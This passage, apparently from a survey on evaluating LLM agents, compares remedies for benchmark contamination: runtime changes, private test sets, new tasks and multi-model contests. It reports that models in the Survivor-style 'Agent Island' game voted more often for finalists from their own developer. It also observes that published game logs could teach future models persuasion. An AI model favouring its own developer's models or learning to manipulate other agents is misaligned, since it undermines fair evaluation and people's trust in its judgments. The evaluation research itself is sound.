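If a company plans to use an agent with its own software, the agent's experience with that software is part of what the company wants to measure. Someone who wants to know how the agent will handle unfamiliar software needs evidence that the gains carry over to it.

Runtime changes sometimes remove the effect of contamination. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning in one environment and tested them in others. Training on SearchQA, in which the agent answers questions by searching, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score in the simulated store WebShop by 18.48 points. Training on BabyAI, a set of tasks in a simple grid world, lowered the same model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. Measuring improvement only in the training environment would not have revealed this difference.

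A private test can serve the same purpose. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on synthetic physics problems. After reinforcement learning, the model's score rose by 5.6 and 5.9 points on two sets of problems adapted from public sources, and by 5.7 points on TPBench, a private, human-written benchmark. If the training had mainly helped the model recall public material, it should have gained more on the adapted public problems than on TPBench. The comparison does not rule out earlier contamination, which may have inflated the model's scores on the public material before this training began.

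### Private tests, new tasks and contests

Runtime changes compete with three other ways to keep a test useful:

| Remedy | What has to stay secret | Main cost | Comparison over time | Realism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runtime changes | Some seeds, and preferably some templates | Building the environment and checking each version | Possible with the same generator, if versions are equally hard | Limited by what the designers can simulate |
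| Private test set | Every task | Writing the tasks and controlling access | Good while the tasks stay the same | Can be high |
| Newly written tasks | Each batch until the test | Writing tasks again and again | Difficult, because batches differ | High if the tasks come from real work |
| Contests between models | Very little | Running many games | Only relative to the opponents | Depends on the game |

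A private test set removes the exposure itself, so it needs none of the four premises, but it works only if the tasks stay secret. An evaluator who tests a commercial model through an online service has to send the tasks to the developer's servers, and the CursorBench leak showed that the owner of a private benchmark can train on it by accident. Akhtar and colleagues' comparison also suggested that secrecy may not prevent saturation.

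Newly written tasks are arguably the most realistic, especially if they come from work that somebody needed done. But they protect against contamination only temporarily. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the same is true of a transformed benchmark that stays fixed after its release.

Scores from tests that vary from agent to agent can be hard to compare, even on the same day. In EMemBench, each agent answers questions about its own game, and longer games tend to produce harder questions. Agents with one memory system, Mem0, averaged 44.4% when the game ended early and 29.2% when it reached the limit of 200 steps, so an agent might score higher by losing early. Li and colleagues can restrict the questions to the first part of the game or give every agent the same recorded game. The recorded game is fairer in one sense, but it favors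 models that read the whole record over agents with a separate memory.

Contests avoid a fixed set of answers altogether. Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, ranks models with a game based on the television show *Survivor*. Seven models with anonymous names hold private conversations, make public pitches and vote out one player in each of five rounds. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. Each model has an estimated skill *λ*, and its chance of winning is

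*λ*ᵢ / Σ *λ*ⱼ,

where the sum runs over all seven players. After 999 games among 49 models, GPT-5.5 had an estimated skill of 5.64 and second-placed GPT-5.2 had 3.10. Against six opponents with a skill of 1, GPT-5.5 would win 5.64/11.64, or 48%, of its games.

A memorized sequence of moves helps little against opponents who react to it, and a better model can always win more often than the current leader. Murphy notes that the ranking could still become uninformative if the best models reached similar skill and beat each other about equally often. Exposure can still help, because the rules are fixed and the published game logs include private conversations and the reasons for each vote. A future model could learn from these logs what persuades the other players.

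Scores also depend on the opponents. Voters were 8.3 points more likely to support a finalist from their own developer than voters from other developers were, and the difference was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists. Adding more OpenAI models to the contest could therefore raise GPT-5.5's score without any change in GPT-5.5. Each game has only one winner, so estimates become precise slowly. After 152 games, GPT-5.5's skill had a 95% credible interval of 3.73 to 7.97. The game mainly tests persuasion, with nothing at stake for the players, so a high rank does not show whether an agent can repair software or use a phone.
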